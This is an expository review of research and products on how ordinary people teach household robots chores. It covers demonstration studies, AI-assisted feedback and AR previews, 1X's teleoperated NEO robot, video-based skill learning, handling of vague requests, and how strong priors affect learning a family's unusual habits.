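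Practice helps people move a robot's arm better, even without guidance. In one experiment, 28 university students, none of them roboticists, were asked to teach a humanoid robot to wipe tables and whiteboards by moving its arm. They did this over five sessions, alone with the robot and without advice on technique. The average share of the surface they cleaned rose from 78.5 percent to 91.2 percent, and they got faster. Nine did well from the start and 15 improved, but four never improved. Those four used both hands less than the others and hardly touched the robot's upper arm. However, the robot only played back one of three recorded routines to make it seem to be learning. The students therefore got better at handling the arm but had no chance to find out which examples a learning program needs.

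### Dividing a chore into reusable parts

A longer chore raises another difficulty, because nobody wants to demonstrate how to lay the table for two people, then three, then four. The teacher has to divide the chore into parts that the robot can recombine. In *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots*, Moorman, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this. Their participants taught a robot arm to mix potting soil from buckets of sand, lime and manure. The researchers then ran a few of these lessons on ten tasks, seven of which nobody had demonstrated.

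| How the person divides the chore | What the robot can do | Tasks solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of each whole mixture | Only the mixtures it has seen | 3 |
| "Scoop and pour sand", "scoop and pour manure" | Any mixture, if the buckets stay in place | 7 |
| Scooping and pouring as separate parts | Any mixture, wherever the buckets are | 10 |

In the first of three experiments, only 10 of 28 people divided the chore without prompting. The researchers then gave them written instructions that explained the idea with the example of cooking eggs and stated that the robot could not touch two objects in the same movement. After that, 24 people divided the chore, but only seven did it finely enough for the robot to cope when the buckets were moved.

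The second experiment compared more direct kinds of help with 24 new participants. Half watched a video of somebody teaching a simpler job, touching some blocks in order. The other half watched the robot act out what it would do, based on their own lessons, once the sand had moved. Both kinds of help improved people's teaching, but participants did not all divide the chore correctly until they had watched an expert teach the soil task itself. Everyone saw that video last, after two rounds of practice, so it may be only partly responsible for the improvement. A maker can also hardly film a lesson for every chore in every home, and one who understood a chore well enough to film it might as well teach it to the robot directly.

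The third experiment is the best evidence that people can learn the general idea. Another 28 people taught the robot to pack a box of food, lay a table, mix soil and sort medicines. They taught each task without help before watching an expert teach it. They divided up the second task much better than the first, and they got faster as they went on. The researchers compared their results on the soil task with those of the earlier participants who had watched the expert teach that same task. People who taught the soil task second or fourth did as well as those earlier participants. The comparison was inconclusive for people who taught it third, and only seven people taught it at each position.

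So an owner might need only a few practice chores, with a video after each, before they can properly teach an unfamiliar chore. But all four settings involved picking things up and putting them somewhere else, so the lesson may not carry over to wiping or folding.

Moorman and colleagues also found that people with experience of teaching children or students recorded fewer parts, but found no sign that they divided the work better. Breazeal and colleagues expect naive users to teach a robot much as they would teach a person, and in Moorman and colleagues' experiment, experience of teaching people gave no clear advantage.

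### Planning advice and a visual preview

Training of this kind comes before the real lesson, so it cannot include feedback on the lesson itself. Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Teaching the Teacher*, that gives people feedback as they teach. They recruited 48 people, with an average age of 26, to teach a robot arm to lay a table and to mix soil, with up to 40 minutes for each task.

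Each person first listed skills for the robot to learn, such as going to a bucket or scooping. They then demonstrated each skill once by moving the robot's arm, and combined the skills into a sequence for each task. The robot learned where a movement should end relative to an object. If a demonstration ended five inches above the sand bucket, the robot could later aim for five inches above the lime bucket.

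All participants could have the real robot replay what it had learned. Some also received planning advice from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model. It drew up its own list of skills for the chore, compared the participant's list with its own, and pointed out skills that were missing, unnecessary, too vague or too narrow. For example, one participant listed only "scoop material" and "pour material", and the model recommended making the trip to the bucket a separate skill.

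The second kind of feedback was a preview in an augmented-reality headset, which showed the person an animated robot performing the new skill in the actual room. Up to four animated robots could perform it at once, each at a different object, to show whether the skill would carry over. The third kind was comments on the demonstrations from the AI model. It received descriptions of the first and last images of a recording and a plot of the arm's path, and judged whether the demonstration was wrong or inefficient.

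The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 12. One had the preview, another had the AI model's advice and comments, a third had all of these, and the fourth had only the replay. Afterwards, the researchers ran everyone's recipes on the real robot. They tested each chore on two tasks that people had known about while teaching, two new tasks with the same objects in the same places, and the two known tasks with the objects moved. The score is the share of checkpoints the robot passed, from 0 to 1. The checkpoints for placing a fork were reaching it with an open gripper, closing the gripper on it, carrying it to the correct side of the plate, and letting go there.

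| Feedback, besides the replay | All tasks | Known tasks | New tasks | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.333 | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| AI model only | 0.313 | 0.462 | 0.319 | 0.156 |
| Preview only | 0.319 | 0.428 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| Preview and AI model | 0.556 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.435 |

Across all tasks, the group given both the advice and the preview did clearly better than each of the other groups. Either kind of help alone raised the score by about 0.12, a gain that could be due to chance with groups of this size. Together they raised it by 0.363, more than the two separate gains combined. This would be expected if the advice helps people choose the right skills and the preview shows whether each skill works, because a mistake of either kind is enough to spoil a recipe. One participant did not trust the AI model's advice to split up the actions because it came without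 an explanation, but the preview showed the reason.

People with both spent longer teaching than people with only the preview or neither, presumably because they were fixing problems that the other groups never noticed.

The comments on the demonstrations did not help. People who used the preview or the planning advice more had slightly better results (correlations of 0.21 and 0.13), but those who asked for more comments did not (−0.02). The AI model sometimes misidentified objects or described things that were not there. Moorman and colleagues therefore left the comments out of their final system. But the group that scored 0.556 could use the comments, so the experiment did not test the final system by itself. The correlations also include each participant several times, which makes them look more certain than they are.

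A score of 0.556 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it measures the share of checkpoints passed, not the share of tasks finished. A robot that picks up a fork and drops it on the wrong side of the plate passes two of the four checkpoints and scores 0.5, but somebody still has to move the fork. When objects had moved, as they will in any home, even the best group's robots missed more than half of the checkpoints.

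People with less experience of robots or more negative attitudes towards them used the preview less, so a maker could not rely on the buyers who most need the preview to put on the headset.

### Predicting what the robot will do

An owner who can't teach a robot perfectly could still use it safely by knowing when it will fail. Moorman and colleagues measured this too. Before the final runs, participants rated four statements about each task, such as "The robot will succeed at accomplishing the task with the recipe I created". The researchers converted the ratings to a prediction between 0 and 1 and calculated

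gap = |prediction − actual score|.

A person who was completely confident in a robot that then scored 0.4 would have a gap of 0.6. The gap was smaller for people with all the feedback than for people with only the replay, both over all tasks and over the new and rearranged ones. On the known tasks, the researchers found no clear difference. The predictions were also not clearly better with all the feedback than with only the preview or only the AI model.

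The smaller gap between expected and actual scores does not necessarily mean that people had become better judges of their robots. If everyone had expected a score of 0.8, the gap would have been about 0.61 for the group with only the replay, whose robots scored 0.193, and about 0.24 for the group with all the feedback, whose robots scored 0.556. The second gap would have been smaller only because the robots scored higher. A better test would be whether people could predict which tasks their robot would fail.

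Trust followed a similar pattern. People who made more use of the preview and the AI model trusted the robot more, while those who more often replayed skills on the real robot trusted it less and found the work harder. The replays may have caused this, or people whose robots kept failing may have replayed more. Either way, higher trust is a doubtful benefit, because a robot that misses nearly half of its checkpoints doesn't deserve much trust.

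### From the laboratory to a home

The people in these experiments were mostly young, with an average age of about 21 in the first two 2023 experiments, 23 in the third, and 24 in the maze experiment. Only Cakmak and Takayama's participants covered a wide range of ages. In the first 2023 experiment, people who scored higher on an informal online IQ test divided the chore better, so studies of university students may overstate how well the general public would do.

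The laboratories also lacked many of the difficulties of a home. In the 2026 experiment, the robot located objects using printed markers, and the researchers wrote the description of each chore that the AI model relied on.

Better teaching may also matter less with some learning methods. *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* reports on 40 people who spent 200 sessions with a robot designed to keep learning over time. Experts and non-experts taught it differently, but their teaching style had no effect on how well it performed.

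The most important limit is that the researchers chose the goal in these experiments and explained it to the participants. In the 2026 experiment they also gave the AI model the list of tasks. Feedback therefore helped the robot carry out a goal that everyone already knew. At the first dinner, a preview would show an animated robot carrying the plates and the glass to the counter, as the owner wanted, but it would not reveal the robot's uncertainty about clean dishes. A preview of a table with a clean bowl would expose the problem, but only if somebody thought of including the bowl.

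A study planned by Moorman and colleagues with people who look after older adults comes closer to these conditions. They published the plan in August 2026, without results. The participants will make three visits to the Aware Home, a research house at Georgia Tech. On the first visit, they will practise teaching in several settings and watch an expert's version after each, as in the 2023 experiment. On the second, they will teach new tasks with planning advice, the preview and the replay, but without comments on their demonstrations, a form of feedback that had failed to help. On the third, they will choose and define their own chores.

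On that third visit, the researchers will not have written the goal into the software beforehand, so they have added an AI model that questions the participant about the chore until the description is detailed enough for the planning advice to work. A depth camera and object-recognition software will replace the printed markers, although the system still needs a stored shape for each object it tracks.

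A second group will skip the first visit, so that the researchers can see whether practice beforehand adds anything to feedback during the lesson. Both groups will get the feedback, so the study cannot show how much better it is than no feedback. The researchers will again measure the gap between people's predictions and the robot's scores, so an improvement could again come from better robots as well as better judgement.

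## The view that makers and pretrained models should do the teaching

Planning advice and previews make owners better teachers, but owners still have to do the teaching. Some companies conclude that owners should teach as little as possible. These companies' trained employees and a pretrained model do most of the teaching, and the owner only has to ask for a chore or show it once.

The best argument for this view starts from the hypotheses about clearing the table, nearly all of which are wrong in nearly every home. Hardly anybody wants a robot that moves only these two plates, or one that puts things down on an exact patch of counter when something already stands there. Leonardo began with the narrowest reading and needed corrections to widen it. A model trained on thousands of hours of people clearing tables could give such readings almost no probability from the start. In Bayes' rule,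 the model supplies a good prior, P(h), and a better prior means a demonstration has to provide less evidence. If the prior already favors what people usually mean, one example or one sentence may be enough.

Owners are also not very good at the physical part. Slipping grips and poor alignment caused most of the failures in Vanc and colleagues' replays, and being clearer about the goal does not stop a grip from slipping. A company can pay people to practise driving the robot and learn how it learns, and can throw out their bad recordings. The company can also copy what one robot has learned to all the others, whereas an owner's teaching improves only one robot.

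### What NEO does alone

The Californian company 1X sells its humanoid robot NEO on these terms, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from its first day. Owners can also give it a list of chores and a time to do them. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it through the chore remotely, which 1X calls Expert Mode.

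1X's own descriptions don't make clear which chores NEO can do by itself and which need an Expert. The launch announcement lists folding laundry among the chores NEO does at the press of a button, but the product page, *NEO Home Robot*, gives "Get the door" as its example of what the robot does by itself and "Laundry" as its example of an Expert session. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimates that NEO probably can't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds alone.

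Early journalists saw little of NEO working on its own. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, warned that it "still needs help". According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, in one of the first press trials NEO took more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of these movements. So the slowness came from operating the robot's body, and a better model of what owners mean would not have made it faster.

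1X has been open about the human help, and its videos also show the robot working alone, taking a mug from someone's hand and carrying it to the kitchen, watering a plant and putting dishes away. But early owners will get only basic skills, and SMARTmania reports that 1X blocks cooking at first.

The owner chooses the time of an Expert session and gives the Expert access by voice or phone. While the Expert is connected, light rings change colour where the robot's ears would be. The Expert sees the room through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about the eye level of an adult, and moves its body using a VR headset, which Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* identifies as the Quest 3. The session gets the chore done and gives 1X a recording for training the model that all NEOs share.

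Owners can also drive NEO from anywhere in the world, using the phone app and a VR device. But 1X presents this as remote control, and mentions learning only in connection with its Experts and with continued use of the robot. It therefore offers owners no method for teaching NEO a chore of their own. Flourish, by contrast, has owners demonstrate chores with a phone app.

Few of the buyers can have tried any of this. 1X reported in *NEO Factory* (30 April 2026) that customers had reserved 10,000 robots within five days of the launch, each with a refundable $200 deposit. The first robots produced went to 1X's own staff for testing at home, and the company repeated its promise to start customer deliveries in 2026. When SMARTmania wrote about the robot after the factory opened, the first American households had not yet switched theirs on. 1X had also begun to admit members of the public to a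 private early-access programme. The 10,000 reservations are therefore evidence of interest in a home robot, but we can't yet tell from them how well one learns in a customer's home.

### The operator has to understand the owner too

Teaching by operators already looks workable in factories. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, announced a wheeled humanoid called AIR in November. A human operator controls AIR from its first shift, and the company records every run. Its software learns from the recordings until the robot can do the job itself, typically within a month. The operator stays on hand for anything the robot has not seen before.

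Homes provide far fewer repetitions than factories. A factory robot may handle the same cable thousands of times in a month, while a family that books an Expert for the laundry once a week supplies four lessons a month. A maker can reply that it learns from all its customers together, and 10,000 such families would supply 40,000 lessons a month. But if each session took an hour, the 10,000 sessions a week would require 250 Experts working 40 hours each.

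Forty thousand lessons in folding shirts should teach a robot a lot about shirts, but they would help less with the question Breazeal and colleagues started from, because the Expert is not the person who wants the chore done. An Expert in California who finds a clean bowl among the dirty plates must work out whether the owner wants it cleared. People are good at this, and an Expert can ask an owner who is at home. But 1X suggests that owners schedule chores and come back to a cleaner house, so the owner may be out.

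In Expert Mode, an employee instead of the robot infers what the user wants, and the robot learns from the employee's interpretation. If the employee guesses wrong, the recording shows a confident, skilful demonstration of the wrong task, like the lessons given by teachers in Berlin's thesis who had misread their instructions.

A trained operator's recording also lacks the hesitations and odd choices that come from the owner's preferences. That helps when teaching a robot how to grip an object, but when teaching it where things go, the owner's clumsy demonstration may contain the information the robot needs.

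### Generating a video of the chore

1X expects to need its Experts less and less. In January 2026 it introduced a second way of controlling NEO, which it calls a world model. Most recent robot models predict the robot's movements directly from a camera image and an instruction. According to 1X, such models need tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot data to learn tasks that people find simple. Its world model first generates a short video of the task the owner asked for, then converts the video into movements. The model learned from an enormous amount of internet video, mostly of people rather than robots, so the company expects it to cope with objects and tasks that nobody has demonstrated to NEO.

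SMARTmania describes clips in which NEO steams and irons a shirt, opens sliding doors and scrubs a plate this way. The robot still struggles with pouring and drawing. It is also slow, because the model needs about 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement. If the robot had to stop and plan before each stretch, a minute of movement would take nearly three and a half minutes.

The boldest claim for the world model was that NEO could turn any request into new actions, even without earlier examples. *Neo humanoid maker 1X releases world model to help bots learn* reports that a company spokesperson then clarified that NEO cannot currently do a new task as soon as someone asks. The robots send back video linked to particular requests, and 1X adds it to the world model and sends the improved model to all the robots. An owner whose request fails contributes to a later update, much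 as with an Expert session, but can do little to speed it up.

A generated video also has to settle questions that the owner has not thought about. For example, a video of somebody clearing a table must show what happens to the clean bowl. The model will fill in whatever was most common in its training videos, so it chooses a hypothesis without listing the alternatives. The choice will often be sensible, but it is based on what other people do in their kitchens, and the robot has no particular reason to treat it as a guess.

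### Learning a skill from one human video

Other researchers let the person show the task, but make this take as little effort as possible. *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of robot arms that can learn a new skill from one video of a person doing it. This takes 29 seconds on average, and the robot then succeeds in 62 percent of attempts.

Earlier methods also gave robots human videos, but the robots made poor use of them. One reason is that people and robots work at different speeds. During training, a typical model learns to predict what the robot will do a fixed time ahead. It can do this fairly well from the robot's own movements, so training does little to make it use the video.

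HOST measures progress through the task instead of time. Suppose a person puts a cup on a shelf in 10 seconds, a robot takes 30, and both move at a steady pace. When the robot is 12 seconds in, it is 40 percent of the way through, which corresponds to the 4-second mark in the video of the person. If the model has to predict one second ahead in the video, its target is the robot's state at 50 percent, which is 15 seconds in. The prediction now depends on what the person does next, so the model has to use the video to get it right.

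Once trained, the robot repeats three steps:

1. It compares what its cameras show with the video and works out how far it has got. If its gripper has just closed on the cup, it finds the moment when the person's fingers did so.
2. It takes the next part of the video, where the hand lifts the cup, and predicts what its own cameras would show if its gripper were lifting the cup.
3. It works out which arm movements would produce those images, and makes them.

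The second step deals with the correspondence problem because the robot only has to bring about the scene it has predicted, not copy the hand, and can use whatever movements suit its own arms.

All this depends on a lot of earlier teaching. The model first learned from 193,462 recordings of robots doing 229 tasks. The researchers paired different recordings of the same task, using one as the demonstration and the other as the attempt to follow it. They then added 5,847 videos of people, each matched with robot recordings of the same task. Pairs of human and robot recordings are scarce, and training in this order reduces the number needed.

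The tests covered 50 tasks that required skills absent from the training data, with 20 attempts at each and the objects in random positions. Chen and colleagues compared HOST with other methods on a subset of these tasks. For the two weaker kinds of method, they report HOST's lead, and the rates in the table are HOST's rate minus that lead.

| Method | What the robot gets for each new task | Average success |
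|---|---|---|
| HOST | One human video | 62% |
| Best earlier method for learning from a video | The same human video | 19% |
| Best model that follows instructions | An instruction in words | 17% |
| Best model with extra training | 50 teleoperated demonstrations | 56% |

The low score for instructions counts against the idea that owners will only have to ask. The models given instructions were large, pretrained and trained further on the same 193,462 recordings, yet they failed about five times in six when a task needed a skill they had not practised. Showing the task worked far better than asking for it, at least with a model built to use a video.

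HOST also did slightly better than the model that skilled operators taught with 50 demonstrations per task. Recording those demonstrations and retraining the model took four to five hours per task. Retraining also reduced the model's success on tasks it had already mastered to 43 percent. HOST keeps its model fixed, so it retains its old skills, and it stores the video, which it can look up when the task recurs.

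If a single video works as well as 50 demonstrations by a skilled operator, an owner has less need of the operator, which weakens part of the case for makers. But the owner's 29 seconds are enough only because somebody else first supplied nearly 200,000 recordings, which strengthens the rest of it.

It is also unclear whether ordinary owners could film a good enough video. The researchers collected the 5,847 training videos themselves, and they tested speed, success, retention of old skills and tolerance of changed conditions, but not how first-time users teach. An owner might film from behind their own shoulder, stop to answer the door, or do two things at once.

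HOST also has no step for choosing between hypotheses about the goal. Evaluators judged each attempt against a criterion for that task, so the goal was never in doubt. A video of the first dinner would show the plates and the glass going to the counter, and the robot would follow that procedure. The next morning, with a clean bowl and a half-finished coffee on the table, the robot would still have the video but no information about which things in it mattered. The 62 percent success rate, already too low for most chores, measures only how often the robot succeeds once somebody has settled what the chore is.

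### Vague requests

People rarely explain a chore and often do not even name it. Somebody who says "I'm thirsty" wants a drink and expects the listener to work out the rest. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE, a system for handling such requests. An affordance is what an object allows a person to do with it. A cup affords drinking, and so does a bowl, which can be used if there is no cup.

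AIDE passes the request to GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, which names the object the person probably needs and describes its main features. Other software finds the objects in the camera image that best fit the description, and GPT-5 picks one. For quicker decisions, the system also keeps a library of requests it has already handled. GPT-5 scores each request on 19 qualities that a suitable tool would need, and scores each tool on the same 19. The library places requests and tools with similar scores close together, so when a new request comes in, the system can look up what worked for similar ones.

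Across 400 tests, AIDE planned the task correctly more than 80 percent of the time and did better than the existing systems the researchers compared it with. The tests paired 100 requests with pictures of rooms, half real and half computer-generated. In some pictures the right object was plainly visible, and in others it was unclear or missing.

This is good evidence that a pretrained model can work out which object a remark calls for. A naive user doesn't have to teach the robot that thirsty people want cups. But the researchers had GPT-5 write the requests and then rephrase them so that they no longer named the tool. The 100 test requests came from the same collection as the ones in the library. The results therefore show how AIDE handles vague requests written by a language model, and people in real households may be vague in other ways.

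More importantly, the answers to these requests are common knowledge. Any visitor could work out what to bring a thirsty person, but not what "the usual" means or which of three cups the owner's daughter refuses to drink from. General knowledge doesn't settle a request that depends on such details, and a model that guesses anyway may do harm, especially if it is as slow to stop guessing as the language models were with the literal speaker.

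General knowledge also does not make a model good at judging a particular lesson. ChatGPT-4o's comments on recorded demonstrations did not help the people who received them.

Some information is easier to give by pointing than by talking. *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cleaning under a sofa while avoiding the power strip near its left leg. In this system, the user photographs the room, draws on the photo where the robot should go or what it should avoid, and can add a few words. The software splits the drawing into segments and turns each into a simple command, such as moving forward, turning, or covering an area. The robot checks for obstacles with its own cameras as it works. The model learned from more than 20,000 real indoor scenes and 15,000 generated ones, so it doesn't need a map of the home or any training by the owner.

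In a study with 32 participants, 92 percent of those aged 65 or over managed to specify a cleaning task within three attempts, compared with 48 percent using menus on a tablet. The gap is large, but only some of the 32 participants were in that age group, so a few people account for much of it.

AnyUser suggests a sensible division of work, in which the maker supplies the cleaning skill and the owner shows the robot where to clean, which the maker cannot know. This suits wiping and vacuuming because the owner mostly wants to convey a place. The owner of the dinner table could circle the clean bowl and write "leave this", and the robot would leave that bowl that evening. But the drawing would not show whether the robot should leave a clean plate the following week.

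### What the person cannot see

What a request means also depends on what the speaker has noticed. If the owner says "take the rest to the kitchen" while a bowl is hidden behind the vase, "the rest" may or may not include the bowl. Leonardo could detect such problems by comparing its teacher's beliefs with its own.

Unlike Leonardo, which handled things hidden from the person, AIDE handles things hidden from the robot. When it cannot find a suitable object in view, it works out where one is likely to be hidden and sends the robot to look there. Its method does not estimate what the speaker can see, and its tests consist of a request and a picture, with no second viewpoint.

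Better general knowledge would not close this gap by itself. A prior describes what people tend to want, but to judge whether the owner left the bowl on purpose, a robot has to work out where the owner was standing at the time, and do so again in each room. A model might learn to do this from enough data, or an engineer might build it in, as Breazeal and colleagues did. NEO's wide-angle cameras would at least let it see where the owner is.

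AnyUser largely avoids the problem, because the person and the software both work from the same photograph. If the vase hides the bowl in the picture, neither can see the bowl. The robot may still find it on reaching the table, and will then have information that the owner did not have when drawing. Leonardo asked a question in that situation.

### Habits that are in no training set

Even a model that perfectly understood what people usually mean would not know what a particular family means. Chen and colleagues want robots that can learn quickly partly because tasks vary with objects, tools, procedures and users' preferences, and nobody can foresee every situation. EQT, an investment firm that backs 1X, accepts the point too, saying in *Meet NEO, the Robot Ushering In The Age of The Home Robot* that each NEO will in time know its owner's preferences, such as where particular things belong.

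Even if few homes differ from the norm on any one custom, many may differ on at least one. Suppose a robot's defaults cover 100 customs, from where the mugs go to whether the back door stays open, and each default suits 99 households in 100. If the customs are independent, the chance that all 100 defaults suit a given household is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Nearly two-thirds of households would have to correct at least one. On average, 99 percent of the defaults would be right, but in a home where one was wrong, the robot would repeat the mistake every day until somebody taught it otherwise.

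A strong prior also makes that teaching slower. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "clear all the tableware" and 0.01 to "leave clean bowls for breakfast". With the same likelihoods as in the earlier example, each evening the bowl stays on the table multiplies the odds in favour of the unusual rule by nine.

| Evenings on which the owner leaves the bowl | Probability of "leave clean bowls", starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.01 |
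|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.88 |

With the weaker prior, one demonstration is enough to make the unusual rule the more likely one, but with the prior of a model that has seen how most people live, the owner needs three and has to put up with the wrong behaviour in the meantime. The same knowledge that lets the robot work without teaching in most homes makes it treat the other owners' lessons as mistakes. A direct statement, such as "always leave the clean bowls", would be quicker if the robot gives the owner's words more weight than its prior. NEO's memory, which 1X advertises as a way to personalise the robot, might store such a statement, but that doesn't guarantee the robot will change how it does the chore.

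Makers could also try to collect the habits, but they will learn least from the homes and rooms where habits are most private. SMARTmania reports that owners can stop 1X from using their data and can mark rooms the robot may not enter. A NEO barred from the bathroom cannot clean it, even with an Expert, and learns nothing about how the family keeps it.

Owners have reason to use these settings. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba robot vacuum photographed the homes of people who had agreed to test them. Contractors in Venezuela who labelled the pictures to train the software shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. 1X promises to blur people in the Expert's view, but the Expert could still read letters left on a table.

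If makers and pretrained models teach everything that homes have in common, the owner has to teach only the exceptions, which are hard to show by example. A household might have an unusual rule about clean bowls, but on most evenings there is no clean bowl on the table, so the household clears it as any other would. A demonstration on such an evening matches the robot's default, so the owner has no reason to think that something is missing, and the robot has no evidence of it.

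## Whether ordinary people show enough for their meaning to be recovered

Intent inference needs evidence, so it cannot recover a rule about clean bowls from an evening with no clean bowl on the table. It can, however, help the robot correctly interpret a flawed demonstration. For example, if the vase hides a dirty plate from the owner, a robot that takes this into account will not assume the owner left the plate there on purpose.

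But if the owner would have done the same thing under either hypothesis, modeling the owner won't help distinguish them. Only the prior, another demonstration or an answer to a question can do that. So the case for intent inference depends partly on which of these problems people cause more often without coaching.

### Rewards meant as advice

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Breazeal, Thomaz (2006) had 18 people teach a character called Sophie to bake a cake in a computer game. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could handle flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The players could only send rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse, either for the situation in general or for one object. The instructions described these rewards as feedback.

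Fifteen of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with it, so the reward could only mean "pick this up". Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had used last.

The game's learning method, Q-learning, credits each reward to the action just taken. It keeps a value Q for every action a in every state s. When an action leads to a new state s′ and a reward r, the program updates the value:

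Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × (r + 0.75 × [highest Q in s′] − Q(s, a)).

Suppose all values start at 0 and Sophie has just turned from the table to the shelf. The player gives the empty bowl a reward of 1. The value of turning to the shelf rises to 0.3 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. The player clearly meant to encourage picking up the bowl, but the program credited the reward to the turn. When Thomaz later gave players a separate way to point out an object, non-experts taught Sophie more effectively.

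Players also praised more than they criticised, with 69.8 percent of their rewards positive on average. Most already leaned that way in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was doing much right. Thomaz suggests that they were encouraging the character, as they would a person. A program that takes this praise literally will treat random early moves as correct. Criticism is more informative when it comes from someone who praises most things. In a later version, Sophie responded to criticism by trying to undo the last action, and learned more efficiently.

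People may stop giving these signals if the learner does not respond to them. Many players stopped rewarding particular objects after a while because they noticed that it made no difference. But they gave more rewards per action as the session went on, apparently because they saw that rewards in general were helping.

The players rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so not all were new to it, and their mistakes in a game did no physical damage. But people give similar clues to their intentions when they steer real robots. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) reports on 40 non-experts who each steered a robot once to put toppings on ice cream, 34 of them successfully. Fourteen shook the jar slightly after picking it up, to test the grip, and 17 poured out a few toppings first to see whether the jar was in the right place. A robot that worked out the purpose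 of the shake could check its grip in its own way instead of shaking every jar.

### Steps that go without saying

People also leave out what they take for granted. In *Issues in Human/Robot Task Structuring and Teaching*, Saunders, Otero and Nehaniv (2007) asked four people to train a robot five centimetres wide. It had to lower its gripper arm when a light shone on it and keep the arm raised otherwise. The teachers moved the arm through a computer while the robot recorded each situation and the matching action. Afterwards, the robot repeated the action it had recorded for the most similar situation.

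| Arm | Light | What the robot should do | Did the teachers show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Off | Keep the arm up | No |
| Up | On | Lower the arm | Yes, all four |
| Down | Off | Raise the arm | Yes, all four |
| Down | On | Keep the arm down | No |

When the teachers switched on the light, the robot lowered its arm, immediately raised it again, and kept doing this while the light was on. "Arm down, light on" differed in one respect from each of the two situations the teachers had shown, and the program matched it to the one that called for raising the arm. All four teachers were surprised. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the teachers had assumed an unspoken "and keep it there", which a human learner would have understood.

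A robot could repair this flaw with very little knowledge of people. The simplest fix would be to do nothing in any situation the teacher had not shown, but then the robot would also do nothing with a plate it had never seen before. Saunders and colleagues met the same problem in more complex lessons, where similarity alone could not separate situations that called for no action from those that called for a familiar one. The robot needs some knowledge of what the teacher is trying to achieve.

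The researchers also had 12 people show a robot how to lay a table for one in a university test flat. They asked everyone to hold up each object and then indicate clearly where it belonged. Of the four people they describe, one described the positions in detail, placing the knife "on the right hand side of the plate". Another said "Put the plate here" and then did little more than name each object. An experimenter made the robot say things like "I understand" after each object, so nobody had much reason to add anything.

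A robot that saw the fork being put down could record its position but could not determine whether it belonged beside the plate or at a fixed distance from the edge of the table. A pretrained model could settle that for most families, but if a family sets a left-handed daughter's place differently, the robot would still need the words that these teachers left out.

### Examples of what does not count

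*Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) compared 24 everyday teachers with the best possible teacher. The everyday teachers used paper shapes in four colours and two sizes to teach a humanoid robot called Simon the word "house", which meant a pink triangle on top of any square. They put two shapes in front of the robot and told it "this is a house" or "this is not a house", or asked it whether the shapes made a house.

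Six features describe each pair, namely the colour, shape and size of the upper and lower piece. After one example of a house, each feature may or may not matter, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 hypotheses. A perfect teacher needs four more examples:

| Example | Label | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|
| Large pink triangle on large yellow square | House | 64 |
| Small pink triangle on small green square | House | 8 |
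| Small orange triangle on small green square | Not a house | 4 |
| Small pink circle on small green square | Not a house | 2 |
| Small pink triangle on small green circle | Not a house | 1 |

The small house on the green square shows in one step that neither the house's size nor the square's colour matters. Each counterexample then changes one thing that does matter.

Of the 24 people, 22 started with a house. Most of their later houses were informative too, although only two people ever changed everything irrelevant at once. Counterexamples were harder, and only about a third were as informative as possible. The rest either repeated what the robot could already work out or changed so much at once that it could not tell which change had mattered.

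Six of the 24 teachers narrowed the robot's hypotheses down to one, and they used nearly 11 examples on average instead of five. The robot classified each pair by a majority vote of its remaining hypotheses, so it could still get every pair right after 14 of the lessons. The other ten teachers stopped while it was still making mistakes.

People did not teach better when they tried to be efficient. In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon, and 18 of them got it to classify everything correctly. The researchers then asked ten of the 20 to teach another concept with as few examples as possible, and only seven succeeded. Explaining the best strategy to the other ten helped mainly with the positive examples.

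In a kitchen, a clean plate that the owner leaves beside a dirty one is a good counterexample, because the two differ in only one respect. Simon's teachers found such examples hard to choose, even though they knew the rule exactly and had every piece within reach. An owner would also have to think of fetching a clean plate from the cupboard.

A robot can still learn without counterexamples if it picks the narrowest rule that fits the examples, as Leonardo did in the button lesson, and the teacher varies everything that doesn't matter. For the two houses in the table above, the narrowest rule that fits both is "pink triangle on a square", which is already correct. People vary the irrelevant details fairly well, if slowly. The method goes wrong when one of those details stays the same by accident. If all the family's plates are white, the robot may conclude that only white plates go to the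 counter.

People also give more information when the learner can answer. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) asked ten people to teach a simulated robot to build walls from coloured blocks, while a researcher supplied the robot's replies over a video call. Without training, the teachers gave definitions, added more examples, tested the learner and corrected it. When the learner said it didn't know "left of", one teacher pointed to two blocks that showed the relation.

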